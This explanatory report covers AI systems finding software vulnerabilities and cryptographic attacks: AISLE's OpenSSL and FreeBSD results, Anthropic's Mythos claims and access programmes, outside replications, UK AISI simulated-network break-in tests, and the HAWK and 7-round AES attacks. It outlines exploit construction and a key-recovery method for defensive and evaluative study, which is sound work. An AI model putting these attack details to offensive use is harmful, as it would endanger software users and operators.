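AISLE's results with OpenSSL are unusually good evidence that bugs found by AI can be real, because OpenSSL's maintainers decided whether to accept them. On 27 January 2026, OpenSSL announced 12 new vulnerabilities, all found by AISLE's AI system, according to AISLE's *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days*. People chose the targets and supervised the system, but the company says they didn't do the searching.

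OpenSSL rated one of the 12 bugs high severity, one moderate and ten low. The worst was a buffer overflow that an attacker could trigger before the software checked any cryptographic key. Flaws that OpenSSL rates high or worse have averaged fewer than one a year. Three of the bugs were more than 25 years old. A human researcher independently reported one of the bugs 33 days after AISLE did. In five cases, the official release used the patch that AISLE's system proposed.

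OpenSSL is strict about what it calls a vulnerability, and often fixes a reported problem as an ordinary bug or rejects it, so the 12 records show that the findings were real. They don't give AISLE's success rate, because the company doesn't say how many of its reports OpenSSL rejected. One reader of AISLE's post passed on a remark that none of the 12 flaws affected BoringSSL, Google's version of the library. He suspected that OpenSSL's code was in poor shape and so an easier target than its reputation suggests.

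The day before OpenSSL's announcement, Stenberg said that curl would stop paying for vulnerability reports. Since 2019 its bug bounty had paid more than $90,000 for 81 genuine vulnerabilities. But in July 2025 he estimated that about 20 percent of submissions were worthless AI-generated text, and that only 5 percent of that year's submissions were real vulnerabilities. At that rate, a maintainer has to read 20 reports on average to find one vulnerability, which is 60 hours of work even at three hours a report.

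Some of the best reports curl received also came from AI. AISLE's findings led to five CVE records, including three of the six that curl fixed in its January release. The company then privately reported more than 30 other issues, most of them valid. But because the bounty was open to anyone, people who understood nothing about curl could submit a model's output in the hope of a payment, and the maintainers had to do the work of checking it.

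One of AISLE's readers suggested that curl require a $1,000 deposit and return it with a $10,000 prize if it accepted the bug. Another objected that most human reporters wouldn't risk the money. Dropping bounty payments is simpler, and it doesn't stop a careful finder from reporting a bug.

### Who does the checking now?

Reports have improved since then. Anthropic says in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (October 2026) that maintainers used to receive mostly rubbish from language models and now get high-quality reports. It cites CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities, on which models' scores rose from under 20 percent at the start of 2025 to over 85 percent in 2026. The constraint was now the number of people available to check the results, and Anthropic had by then reviewed only about 6,000 of its 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities.

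OSS Scanner, which the company launched with that announcement, avoids the shortage by letting projects that sign up receive findings without waiting for human review. VulnCheck objects that this shifts the checking to maintainers. It cites curl, which had decided that 19 of 34 published OSS Scanner reports were not vulnerabilities.

At most 44 percent of those reports were vulnerabilities. That is far below 94.2 percent, but that figure is a hired firm's verdict on selected findings from many projects, while this one is a maintainer's verdict on unreviewed findings from one project. 44 percent is much higher than the 5 percent that curl's bounty was getting in 2025, and about twice the share among the Firefox reports that Mozilla was glad to have. Some of the 19 may still have been bugs worth fixing.

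Whether a project wants unchecked reports depends mostly on its staff. Mozilla has engineers who can sort through a hundred crashes and learn something from the duplicates. According to Anthropic's May report, some open-source maintainers had so little time that they asked the company to send its reports more slowly. The company has since partnered with Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, to help maintainers process and sort the reports they receive. Making OSS Scanner voluntary is probably right, as long as maintainers who sign up can also pause it.

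### Why so few patches?

Anthropic gave three reasons in May for the low number of patches. Most of the reports were recent and still within the 90-day disclosure deadline. Some maintainers had fixed bugs without publishing an advisory, so Anthropic had to search for the patches itself and probably missed some. Finally, maintainers were already overloaded when the reports arrived.

The 90-day explanation no longer applies to the early reports. All 1,596 bugs that Anthropic had reported by 22 May were past 90 days by late August. Even if all 629 patches in the November count were for that early group, 39 percent of the group's bugs would have been fixed after more than five months. The true share is probably lower, since some patches must have been for later reports. However, patches that Anthropic missed could raise it, as could duplicates in the May total, because there would be fewer bugs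 to fix.

Newer reports, though, may be unfixed simply because they are recent. Garrity counted about 2,300 disclosed or fixed findings on the ledger in early September, so more than half of the November total seems to have been disclosed, or at least recorded, in the two months after that. Many of those bugs will get patches later, so the overall figure of 12 percent is a poor guide to how many bugs maintainers will eventually fix.

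Writing the patches doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. In May, serious bugs found by Mythos took an average of two weeks to patch, though that average presumably excludes bugs that hadn't been fixed yet. In the first three weeks of Anthropic's Claude Security tool, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic says they could move quickly because they were fixing their own code, while an open-source fix usually has to go through coordinated disclosure and a volunteer maintainer.

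Vendors' public records also suggest that they are fixing many more bugs than the ledger shows. In *Disclosed CVEs*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Emberson (2026) found that notable organisations published about 1,300 high- and critical-severity CVE records in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos. Large vendors were clearly finding and disclosing more flaws, but the timing doesn't prove that Mythos caused the rise, since other models were improving too.

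### Do attackers use the bugs that AI finds?

Even a real, severe flaw may never be used in an attack. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, combined his own list of flaws credited to Anthropic with a list of AI-assisted discoveries from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative. Attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 flaws, or 1.3 percent. Garrity compared this with 1.4 percent for all vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 and saw no sign that AI-found flaws are more likely to be exploited. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, contrasted the result with warnings of a "vulnpocalypse".

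The comparison is weaker than it looks. To get 1.4 percent, Garrity divided the number of flaws first reported as exploited in those six months by the number of CVE records published in the same period. Many of the exploited flaws were older, since the median delay between publication and exploitation was 80 days. Without them, the overall rate for new flaws would be lower, and AI-found flaws might look riskier than average. Fourteen cases are also so few that they are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.7 to 2.2 percent.

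Google's figures suggest a lower overall rate. Google Threat Intelligence Group published *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) on 30 September. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that the group saw attackers using only 0.23 percent of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026. This rate isn't directly comparable with VulnCheck's 1.3 percent, because the two organizations count exploitation differently. Google recorded 141 exploited flaws in eight months, while VulnCheck recorded 495 in six.

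Half of the flaws that Google thought AI had probably found would let an attacker remotely run code on the victim's machine, compared with 26 percent of the others. On Google's own risk scale, 58 percent of the probable AI finds were medium risk and 39 percent low, compared with 28 percent and 69 percent of the others. That leaves about 3 percent above medium in both groups, so AI was finding a smaller share of low-risk flaws but not a larger share of the most serious ones.

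The researchers think this is mostly because people paying for an AI scan choose important infrastructure over obscure plug-ins. They also warn that public records undercount the flaws AI finds, because CVE records have no standard label for them and cloud companies often fix flaws in their own services without requesting an identifier.

Attackers quickly exploited a few of these flaws. An AI agent from Hacktron found a hole in BeyondTrust's remote-access software that let strangers run commands without logging in. One group of attackers was using it within four days of publication, and five more groups were using it within a week. The researchers in Greig (2026, *Google*) suggest that attackers may be using AI more to study patches and announcements and turn known flaws into attacks than to discover new flaws.

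By November, VulnCheck had traced 442 CVE records to Anthropic and knew of attacks on only two of the flaws. The other 440 may still be important, because defenders want flaws fixed before anyone uses them, and evidence of an attack often surfaces months later. The count also excludes candidates still waiting for review. If an attacker found one of those first, the flaw would have no CVE record, and nothing would connect it to Anthropic's list.

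## Can outsiders reproduce what a restricted model is said to do?

When a developer restricts access to a model, most people can't check its abilities by trying it. Outsiders can still test some of the developer's claims in three ways, which need different kinds of access.

| Kind of replication | What the tester needs | What a success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming a reported flaw | The report or the patch, and the vulnerable version of the software | The flaw is real |
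| Finding the same flaw again | The vulnerable software and any capable model | Other models can find it, given as much help as the tester supplied |
| Repeating the capability on fresh targets | The restricted model, targets its developer didn't choose, and someone to judge the results | The model's successes weren't limited to the developer's examples |

Anyone who has the picture that crashes the invented image library can confirm the flaw, and a student could find it again by running a cheap model on the old code. But even if every flaw a developer names is real, the developer can still give a misleading idea of how often its model succeeds. Someone has to run the restricted model on other libraries and count its failures as well as its successes to learn whether it is good at finding such flaws.

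### What Anthropic announced in April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said had found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described the method and some of the evidence.

They put each program in a container with no internet connection and asked the model, in effect, to find a vulnerability. To avoid finding the same bug hundreds of times, they started each copy of the model on a different file, beginning with the files Claude had rated most likely to contain interesting bugs. The model read the code, ran the program to check suspected bugs, and wrote a report with a proof of concept. Another copy then filtered out bugs that were real but trivial.

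Their subtlest example was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When two computers exchange data, the receiver can report which stretches have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. It didn't check where a reported stretch began. An attacker could give a starting point about two billion bytes from the real one, which made the arithmetic overflow. That starting point then seemed to lie both before the gap and after the last byte received. OpenBSD deleted the only gap on its list, tried to attach a new one to it, and crashed. The search took a thousand runs, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

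Anyone could confirm this flaw from the patch, as they could a 16-year-old flaw in the video library FFmpeg, which Carlini and colleagues said was not critical and would be hard to exploit. But maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the potential vulnerabilities, so Anthropic withheld the details of nearly all the rest. For some of these, it published hashes of the documents containing the details and promised to reveal each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw.

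The claim of "thousands" rested on a sample of 198 reports that contractors had reviewed by hand. Their severity ratings matched Claude's exactly in 89 percent of cases and were within one level in 98 percent. Carlini and colleagues reasoned that if the remaining findings were as accurate, there would be over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more of high severity.

This was a weak basis for a projection, because Anthropic sent its reviewers the bugs it considered most severe, not a random selection. Agreement about severity also doesn't measure how many of the model's reports were false alarms. The larger sample that Anthropic published in May showed much less agreement about severity, though Anthropic's revised projection was still in the thousands.

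When Anthropic repeated its Firefox experiment with Mythos, it got 181 working exploits, compared with two from Claude Opus 4.6. People without access to Mythos could not check that comparison.

### Why Anthropic held the model back

Those exploits were a major reason for restricting the model. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the model's ability to combine steps into a complete attack worried them most. Anthropic engineers with no security training had asked Mythos for an exploit in the evening and found a working one the next morning.

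Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to 11 named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in usage credits. The company expected other developers to build models with similar abilities soon, and wanted the owners of the most important software to fix it before then.

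Carlini and colleagues compared the arrival of language models with that of fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of random inputs until it crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard defensive tool. The researchers expected language models to favour defenders eventually too, but thought attackers could have the advantage at first if developers released the models carelessly.

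In 2019, OpenAI had similarly withheld the full version of GPT-2, a model that wrote convincing text, for fear that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model that November. John Michael Thomas, a reader of Schneier's blog, called the warning about Mythos "pure marketing hype", like the one about GPT-2.

GPT-2's staged release ended with a model that anyone could download and test, while Anthropic said from the start that it didn't plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, since some of the flaws Mythos had found were already patched and open to inspection. Anthropic also published a 244-page model card, its first for a model it wasn't selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

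### Small models, given the right function

Within days of the announcement, the security company AISLE tried to find some of the same flaws with small, cheap models that anyone could use. Fort reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight models he tested detected the FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had featured prominently in its announcement. The smallest model cost $0.11 per million tokens, the units of text that developers charge for.

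The FreeBSD flaw is a buffer overflow. The system copies up to 400 bytes from a network message into a space with only 96 bytes left, so as many as 304 spill over. Mythos had to find the function where this happens, but AISLE gave the models just that function, told them the data came from the network, and asked them to look for vulnerabilities.

The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. One of the eight models identified the whole chain of errors and another identified part of it, while a third classified the code as robust. Fort acknowledges that the prompts often contained hints, such as a suggestion to consider wraparound, the kind of arithmetic error behind the flaw. He describes the results as an upper limit on what the models would achieve searching without help.

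Another test made the FreeBSD result look weaker. After Fort published, Chase Brower gave one of the models the repaired function, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort then ran six of the models three times each on the repaired code. They wrongly called it vulnerable in 12 of the 18 runs, and three models did so every time. The models had identified the dangerous copying step and could mostly do the arithmetic, but they couldn't reliably tell whether the code was safe.

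False alarms about safe code do no harm when the tester has already chosen a function with a bug in it. In a search of a whole operating system they could be crippling, because a model that raised them on 5 percent of 10,000 safe functions would leave someone with 500 reports to reject.

Fort argues that the software around the model should narrow the search and filter out such errors. He points out that Anthropic's own set-up did much the same, and it did help Mythos by ranking files and starting each copy on one of them. But a file can be far longer than a function, and Mythos still had to work out which line of reasoning to follow. Fort also suggests that many cheap models searching everywhere could find more bugs than one expensive model. This test can't show whether they would, because none of the models had to search.

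The models did less well at designing an attack. The full exploit needed more than 1,000 bytes, and the overflow left room for about 304. Mythos had split the attack across 15 network requests. None of the small models suggested this when Fort described the problem, though several proposed other solutions that looked plausible. AISLE didn't run any of those solutions.

AISLE has since produced more persuasive evidence by finding new flaws in FreeBSD. It lists one that lets an attacker run code by sending malicious network settings. Fort reports in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that Anthropic and AISLE each had three CVE records in the same FreeBSD release cycle.

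These were fresh targets, so nobody had told AISLE's system where to look. Its findings show that a specialist company could find new flaws in FreeBSD without Mythos. Three findings from each company are too few to show which system is better, and the companies may have spent very different amounts of effort. Fort also notes that either company may have had other findings still under embargo.

### A government test on simulated networks

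The UK government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests of Mythos. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of exercise. In the first, a model has to break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded 73 percent of the time at the expert level, where no model had completed a task before April 2025.

For the second exercise, the institute built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. The institute estimates this would take a person 20 hours. Mythos finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

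Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. Even so, no model had finished before. Mythos was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so a higher limit would probably have improved the result.

This test, run by people outside Anthropic on fresh targets, supports the company's claim that Mythos can carry out long attacks. But the networks had no active defenders and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI couldn't say whether Mythos could break into a well-defended system. The test also provides little evidence about the thousands of reported flaws, because AISI had set up the weaknesses in its networks for models to find.

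A replication can go wrong because the tester has a different version of the model. Mythos at first failed on another simulated network, Cooling Tower, which represents an industrial site. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that the version given to Glasswing partners in April later finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. Some other tests had used an earlier, weaker version, which performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and several people had concluded from such results that Mythos was unexceptional.

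Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into a single index, on which the April version of Mythos was roughly seven months ahead of the existing trend. That estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 3 to 13 months, and many of the scores came from the developers. Most of the tests measure how well a model builds exploits, and Epoch AI concluded that Mythos was clearly a major advance in that skill.

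It described the size of the advance in finding flaws as unclear. Glasswing partners found far more vulnerabilities after they got Mythos, but they also had up to $100 million in credits to spend on searching. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. To separate the effect of the model from the effect of the money, someone would have to give Mythos and an older model the same budget and the same unsearched code.

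### One scan of curl

In May 2026 the curl project received the results of Mythos's scan of its code. Stenberg (2026) recalls in *curl up 2026 summary* that after he reported a single low-severity flaw, many people replied that curl must be among the most thoroughly checked programs.

Stenberg signed a contract for access to Mythos through Alpha-Omega, the project that helps open-source maintainers, but after weeks of waiting he never got it. Instead, someone he doesn't name ran the model on 178,000 lines of curl's code and sent him a report on 6 May.

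The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, the curl team accepted one. Three others described limitations that curl's documentation already explained, and the last was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty other bugs, with hardly any false alarms.

Stenberg concluded that the hype had been "primarily marketing", and that Mythos was not noticeably better than the tools curl had already used. Those tools, including AISLE's and OpenAI's Codex Security, had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in the previous eight to ten months. He acknowledged that the earlier tools had an advantage because there were more easy bugs to find when they were used, and that Mythos might do better on other software.

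The curl scan is a useful test because it had a fresh target and curl's own maintainers judged the results. But Stenberg didn't control the scan, and he doesn't say how many runs it involved or what it cost. Anthropic had used a thousand runs on OpenBSD. A longer search of curl might have found more.

Curl certainly had more vulnerabilities to find. In late May, Stenberg expected the project to reach 30 published CVE records for the year before the end of June. By November, it had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. Some of the later ones may be in code written after the scan, but Mythos probably missed many that were already there. So the short report didn't mean that curl had almost no flaws, or that one pass with Mythos was enough to find them.

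Anthropic's OSS Scanner gave curl a much larger batch of reports in November. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the service reported 45 vulnerabilities, of which the maintainers accepted five, all of low severity. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have introduced the flaw it warned about.

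The final share of real vulnerabilities was 11 percent, far below the 44 percent maximum implied by the partial count VulnCheck had cited. The share was lower partly because curl had become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. Stenberg doesn't think Anthropic has said which model the scanner uses, so the result can't be treated as evidence against Mythos in particular.

### More data, or more access?

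In April, Schneier and David Lie objected in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay on Schneier on Security, that the public was seeing only "a highlight reel". They accepted that Anthropic was trying to act responsibly, but argued that without the model's false-alarm rate, nobody could tell whether its examples were typical. They called for independent auditing, a requirement to publish overall performance figures, and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers.

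Schneier and Lie also worried about software that the Glasswing partners don't make, such as medical devices and regional banking systems. Mythos might do poorly on unfamiliar code by itself, but an attacker who knew the field could guide it. Fifty companies don't have the expertise to look for every such weakness, so the two wanted specialists in those fields to have access too.

One of Schneier's readers replied that wider access brings its own risk of abuse, especially if professors share the model with their students. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic expected many other developers to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Restricting access until then, it argued, gave defenders time to find and fix flaws. Epoch AI, which does not sell models, also thought that general access to such abilities would require much faster patching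 to prevent a large rise in successful attacks.

Giving defenders time is a reason to restrict the model, but not to withhold statistics about it. An attacker gains little from knowing how many reports were wrong, how many runs a search took or what it cost. Anthropic began publishing some of these figures in May, though it still leaves out the share of unreviewed findings that are false. Deciding who gets access is harder, because a researcher who can test the model's exploits can also use them. Having a few trusted bodies test the model and publish the results, as the UK institute did, is much less risky than giving it to every qualified academic.

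It also matters whether people with access can speak freely. Before the rules changed in May, the US congressman Josh Gottheimer argued that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent threats, as Quartz reported. Anthropic said that there had never been a specific Glasswing non-disclosure agreement, but that it had written confidentiality into partners' contracts at their request because they feared that attackers would target them (Babu, 2026, *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*).

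Once partners were free to publish, their reports became more useful as evidence. Mozilla, for example, judged Mythos as good as elite security researchers but said it had found no new classes of vulnerability. Partners are still an unusual group of testers, because Anthropic chose them and gave them credits. According to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), Anthropic announced in October that partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities, a figure based on its own survey of a limited number of partners.

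### Who can test the model now?

Access grew quickly after April. Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Glasswing on 2 June, while others spent two months lobbying to join, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). OpenAI was also vetting security researchers for access to its more capable tools.

On 9 June Anthropic split one model into two products, described in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for everyone, and its safeguards passed queries on some topics to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 was for a small group of defenders and had some of those safeguards removed. In August Anthropic announced a further expansion of access to Mythos 5 in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, along with $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers.

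The biggest change for outside testers came on 6 October, when Anthropic merged Glasswing with its existing scheme for vetted security teams. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three levels of access:

| Level | Who can apply | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | Organisations and individuals, including independent researchers | Incident response, malware analysis, and checking vulnerabilities |
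| Red Team | Organisations only, for up to 75 people | Authorised break-in tests and building exploits |
| Specialized | Organisations only, for up to 25 people, after a review with the US government | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |

Independent researchers can now apply to use Mythos, and Anthropic aims to answer them within two days. The programme's rules also cover bug bounty research that they do for themselves. But individuals can't apply for the level that allows exploit development, the ability that had worried Anthropic most and had the strongest evidence of an advance. Researchers who want to test it need to work for an approved organisation. Anthropic can also withdraw anyone's access if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

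The programme doesn't offer Mythos Preview, the model in the April announcement. Its oldest Mythos model is 5.1. A researcher who repeats an April result with a newer model shows that the newer model can do it. That is more useful to defenders, but it doesn't establish what Mythos Preview could do.

The public versions are a poor substitute for such a test. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, are again the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In most applications, a security question that triggers Fable's safeguards goes to Opus 4.8. A tester who doesn't notice the switch could measure the older model and wrongly conclude that Anthropic had exaggerated.

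Judging by the scores in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, safeguards now seem to matter more than which model a person can buy. On the CVE Rediscovery test, Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6 percent and Mythos 5.1 scored 78.3 percent. Opus 5.5, which is on general sale, scored 81.3 percent with its safeguards switched off. Anthropic reported all three scores itself, and outsiders can check the Opus result only if the company relaxes the safeguards for them.

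## How are AI-found attacks on cryptography verified?

Outsiders can check an attack on a cryptographic scheme without access to the model that found it. If the attack is fast enough to run, anyone with the attack program can generate a random secret key, give the program only what a real attacker would have, and see whether it recovers the key. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10^38 possible values, too many for a program to find the right one by chance.

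Many attacks are far too slow to run. Cryptographers publish them anyway, because they show that a design is weaker than people thought and because someone may later make them faster. To check such an attack, a reviewer has to follow the mathematical argument, test any parts that are small enough to run, and judge whether the estimate of the resources needed for the full attack is right.

On 28 July 2026 Anthropic published one attack of each kind, both found with Mythos Preview. On 30 November it published an attack on the mathematics behind two current standards. This attack would take far longer to run than known attacks.

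### Attacks that software can check

When an attack can be run, software can do most of the checking. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) gives AI models 191 tasks, most of them based on schemes from past competitions held by NIST, the US standards institute. In each task, a controller program holds the secrets and answers only the requests that a real attacker could make. The model writes an attack script, which counts only if it succeeds again when the benchmark reruns it with new random secrets.

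The researchers tested five models. Each broke between 32 and 42 of the 49 schemes with known practical attacks. The models might have read about those attacks in training, so the researchers checked the records of the successes and found that in many cases the model had used a different attack or a variant of the known one. The other 142 schemes had no known practical attack, and each model broke between 6 and 12 of them at full strength.

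One of those was SpoC, which encrypts messages and protects them from tampering. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 separately worked out how to recover its full 128-bit key from the same two requests. Mythos 5 also found an attack on another scheme, KINDI, that exposed an error in its published security proof. As far as the researchers know, both discoveries were new.

A successful attack script has beaten the program under test, which may not exactly match the design. Some scripts exploited weaknesses in code whose specification was vague on an important point. The researchers also tested weakened versions of many schemes, using Claude Opus 4.8 to help choose the weaker settings, and this sometimes introduced flaws that the originals didn't have. Someone therefore has to read a successful attack to find out what it broke.

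### A hidden symmetry in HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme intended to withstand quantum computers. The owner of a secret key uses it to sign messages, and anyone can check the signatures with the matching public key. On 14 May, NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) announced HAWK as one of the nine. It was the only one that used lattices.

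A lattice is a regular grid of points, like the corners of the squares on graph paper but in hundreds of dimensions. HAWK describes a simple grid with an unusual set of steps from point to point, and these steps are the secret key. The public key gives the lengths of the steps and the angles between them, but not the steps themselves. To forge signatures, an attacker has to find steps in the simple grid with those lengths and angles.

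The best known attack searched for short steps in the disguised grid, which gets exponentially harder as the number of dimensions grows. A symmetry of the grid is a way of moving it onto itself that preserves every distance. In 2025 Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles proved that a suitable extra symmetry would let an attacker search a grid with half as many dimensions, but they didn't know of one for HAWK.

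Mythos found one. HAWK builds its grid from the powers of a complex number, ζ (zeta). Earlier attacks of this type had used the symmetry that swaps ζ with 1/ζ. Mythos replaced ζ with −ζ, which reverses the sign of every odd power. Straznickas and Weis, in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, describe an attack in three steps:

1. Let *B* be the secret key and τ(*B*) the copy of it with those signs reversed. The attacker knows neither, but the combination *V* = *B*⁻¹τ(*B*) satisfies equations that contain only public values. The solutions of these equations form a new lattice with half as many dimensions, and *V* is among its shortest steps.
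2. The attacker searches the new lattice for its shortest steps. The hardest part of this search involves at most *n*/2 + 1 dimensions, where *n* is 256 for HAWK-256.
3. A simple test picks out *V*, and from *V* the attacker computes a key that signs just as well as the original.

Anthropic estimated that this cut the work of breaking HAWK-256 from 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) pointed out that the paper's table lists 2^62 operations for one search under the old method, which would make the reduction a factor of about 17 million. The mismatch affects the size of the improvement but not whether the attack works, because Straznickas and Weis ran it.

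The attack recovered working keys for two HAWK-256 public keys generated by HAWK's own software. The Hacker News (2026) gives its expected time as about three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores. At the end, the program signs a message with the recovered key and checks the signature with HAWK's official software.

HAWK-256 is a practice target, smaller than the sizes the designers proposed for real use. The estimated number of basic operations needed to break HAWK-512 has fallen from 2^150 to at most 2^108, and the estimate for HAWK-1024 has fallen from 2^288 to at most 2^182. Nobody can run either attack, so the new estimates depend on the proof and on the cost model in HAWK's specification. The proof covers all three sizes, and the successful runs against HAWK-256 make a serious mistake in it less likely.

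Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at Anthropic's prices for the model. The person in charge knew theoretical computer science but wasn't a lattice specialist, and mostly gave advice on managing the project, such as how to keep track of ideas. Several copies of the model worked together. One rejected the key idea as infeasible, but another found a way to make it work.

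### Who confirmed the HAWK attack?

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June. On 28 July it published the attack and announced it on NIST's public mailing list. The next day the designers confirmed that the attack roughly halves the size of the hardest search, and withdrew HAWK from the competition. They said that the straightforward repairs, such as doubling the parameters, would make the scheme uncompetitive. NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* page now lists HAWK as withdrawn.

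This is strong confirmation because HAWK's designers knew the scheme better than anyone, had at least four weeks to look for a mistake, and had good reason to want to find one. One of them, Léo Ducas, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that HAWK wasn't completely broken. People could still use it securely, but it would no longer be efficient enough to compete.

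The cryptographer Daniel Apon replied on the mailing list that the result had checked out independently. According to Qtonic Quantum (2026), a company that publishes a newsletter on the subject, this took about five hours. Apon had checked the mathematical reduction, the argument that anyone who can solve the smaller search problem can recover a HAWK key. This is narrower than rerunning the attack, because the reduction can be correct even if the program has a bug. Rerunning the program, however, can miss a gap in the proof for larger keys.

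The Hacker News found no independent rerun when it looked on 29 July. Anthropic had released the code, which can generate fresh HAWK-256 keys to attack, so anyone with a large enough server could rerun the attack. The designers' confirmation makes a rerun less urgent, but it would still be an easy way to settle whether the released program does what Anthropic described.

Other people soon reached related results. An anonymous paper dated 17 July, while Anthropic's attack was still secret, described a weaker attack on HAWK by a different mathematical route. Hengyi Luo later said on the mailing list that it was his and that GPT-5.6 had produced it with little human guidance. Leiden University also reports that, later in the week of Anthropic's announcement, a human reached results similar to the model's. Van Gent thinks his earlier work with Pulles was missing only one modest step. So rediscovery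 is a risk for mathematical attacks as well as software bugs, at least when researchers have already published most of the necessary ideas.

It is also hard to tell what the model contributed. Straznickas and Weis thank the HAWK team for feedback on whom to credit for parts of the attack, and say that AI-assisted work makes credit harder to assign. A program can test whether a recovered key works, but recognising which ideas in the attack are new requires an expert who knows the literature.

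### A claim about HAWK that failed

On 25 June, a month before Anthropic's announcement, four human researchers published a more alarming claim about HAWK. They argued that an attacker could recover its key in polynomial time, meaning that the work would grow so slowly with key size that larger keys would add little protection. Their argument relied on four plausible assumptions, which they said they hadn't yet tested.

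*On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026) describes how Saarinen used Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to build the method for tiny versions of HAWK. The work took two days and perhaps a few hundred prompts. At size 8, 17 of 2,467 attempts passed a crucial step, and at size 16, none of 51 did.

Fifty-one failures are weak evidence, since successes were already rare at the smaller size. Saarinen's better evidence was a quantity that governs how often the step fails. It rose about 360-fold when the size doubled, whereas the paper's formula implied only about eight times as many attempts. He traced the problem to the fourth assumption. Cong Ling, who co-wrote the paper, later acknowledged that colleagues using AI had shown that an assumption was invalid.

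Saarinen has since argued that AI-assisted attacks should always come with either a proof that a computer can check or a working demonstration on a smaller target. His own test case was an attack that people found without AI, so the rule would be sensible for those attacks too. Apon wants the field to agree on a standard for judging such claims, because he expects their number to overwhelm human reviewers.

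### Seven rounds of AES

AES is the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared secret key. It scrambles each 16-byte block by repeating nearly the same set of operations, called a round. AES-128, one version of the cipher, uses ten rounds. Researchers attack versions with fewer rounds to measure the full cipher's safety margin. Mythos improved an attack on a seven-round version.

The attack needs 2^105 chosen plaintexts, which are blocks the attacker picks and has the victim encrypt with the same unknown key. At a billion billion blocks a second, collecting them would take more than a million years.

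Nasr and Carlini's *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box* builds on an attack from 2013. The attacker first makes a huge table of the patterns that the middle four rounds can produce, then guesses nine bytes of key material, uses them to strip away the outer rounds, and looks up the resulting pattern in the table. If the pattern is there, the guess is probably right.

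Mythos devised a fingerprint of the pattern that stays the same whatever the value of one of those nine bytes. The attacker no longer has to guess that byte, which removes a factor of 256. Computing the fingerprint in the obvious way would take as much work as it saved, so the model also cut the work per table entry from about 2^19 lookups to 2^8.6. The estimated running time fell from 2^99 to between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4, depending on how one counts, which makes the new attack 200 to 800 times faster.

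This figure overstates the advance because the attacker still has to collect the same 2^105 blocks. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate* reports that when the researchers rebalanced the attack to reduce its largest resource requirement, they got 2^96.3, compared with 2^99 for the 2013 attack, an improvement of about 6.5 times. The blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) called the AES result "much, much less interesting" than the one on HAWK.

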